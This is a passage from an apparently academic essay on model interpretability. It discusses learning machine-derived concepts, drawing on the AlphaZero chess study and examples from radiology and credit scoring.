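They compare the principle to the result that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other. The comparison shows why simulating a model isn't enough to understand it. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out the calculations of an eight-billion-weight model. At five seconds per multiplication and one multiplication per weight, producing a single word would take over 1,200 years. Someone who lived long enough to finish would understand no more about the word than someone who had watched a computer produce it.

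The chess study supports the principle only slightly. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) describe AlphaZero's extra knowledge as "ultimately not beyond human grasp" in the study's first version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. But they had selected concepts that an early version of AlphaZero could learn quickly, and had discarded nearly all the others. Some of the discarded concepts were probably familiar ideas or peculiarities of a single position, but others may have been impossible to teach. The study shows that people can probably learn some machine concepts, but it does not estimate how many they cannot learn.

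### A concept set that grows

If people can learn new concepts, whether a model is interpretable to someone can change over time. An explanation that means nothing to a radiologist may become a good one after she learns to recognise two new textures. In terms of Barbiero and colleagues' square, her translation of the model's values has changed, and perhaps her reasoning too, while the model has stayed the same. When an explanation fails, teaching the person new concepts can therefore be an alternative to looking for a simpler model or a more familiar concept set.

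The effort of learning the concepts belongs in the comparison, just as the definition of "matched" did. Each grandmaster worked through 36 to 48 difficult positions to learn three or four concepts, and afterwards still disagreed with AlphaZero about half the time. That effort may be worthwhile for a professional who will use a concept for years, but an explanation that requires a course of study is of little use to Lucie, who wants to know about one mortgage.

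Letting a user learn any concept at all could also make the task too easy. The bank could show Lucie thousands of applications that SmartCredit had refused until she could recognise others like them. She would then have a new concept, "the kind of application SmartCredit refuses". An explanation using only that concept would match the output fairly well, but she still would not know why SmartCredit refused her. This is the trick of treating the network's answer as a concept, except that a person has now learned to apply it.

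A new concept therefore has to be useful for more than predicting the model it came from. Chess players can test an idea they learned from AlphaZero by using it against other opponents and seeing whether they win more games. The grandmasters were scored only on their agreement with AlphaZero, which doesn't test whether the ideas help them win. In medicine, doctors could check whether patients with a newly identified texture fare worse, regardless of what the network predicts for them. Concepts from credit scoring models are harder to test, because banks can see whether borrowers repay but seldom whether the people they refused would have repaid.

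Not everyone has to learn the same concepts. A radiologist who has learned "texture 17" could tell a patient that the network found an early sign of disease that doctors have only recently learned to see. The patient would rely on the radiologist, as she already does when a radiologist tells her about joint space narrowing. For her, the explanation is only as good as the evidence that the radiologist has learned to recognize a sign of disease rather than a quirk of the network.
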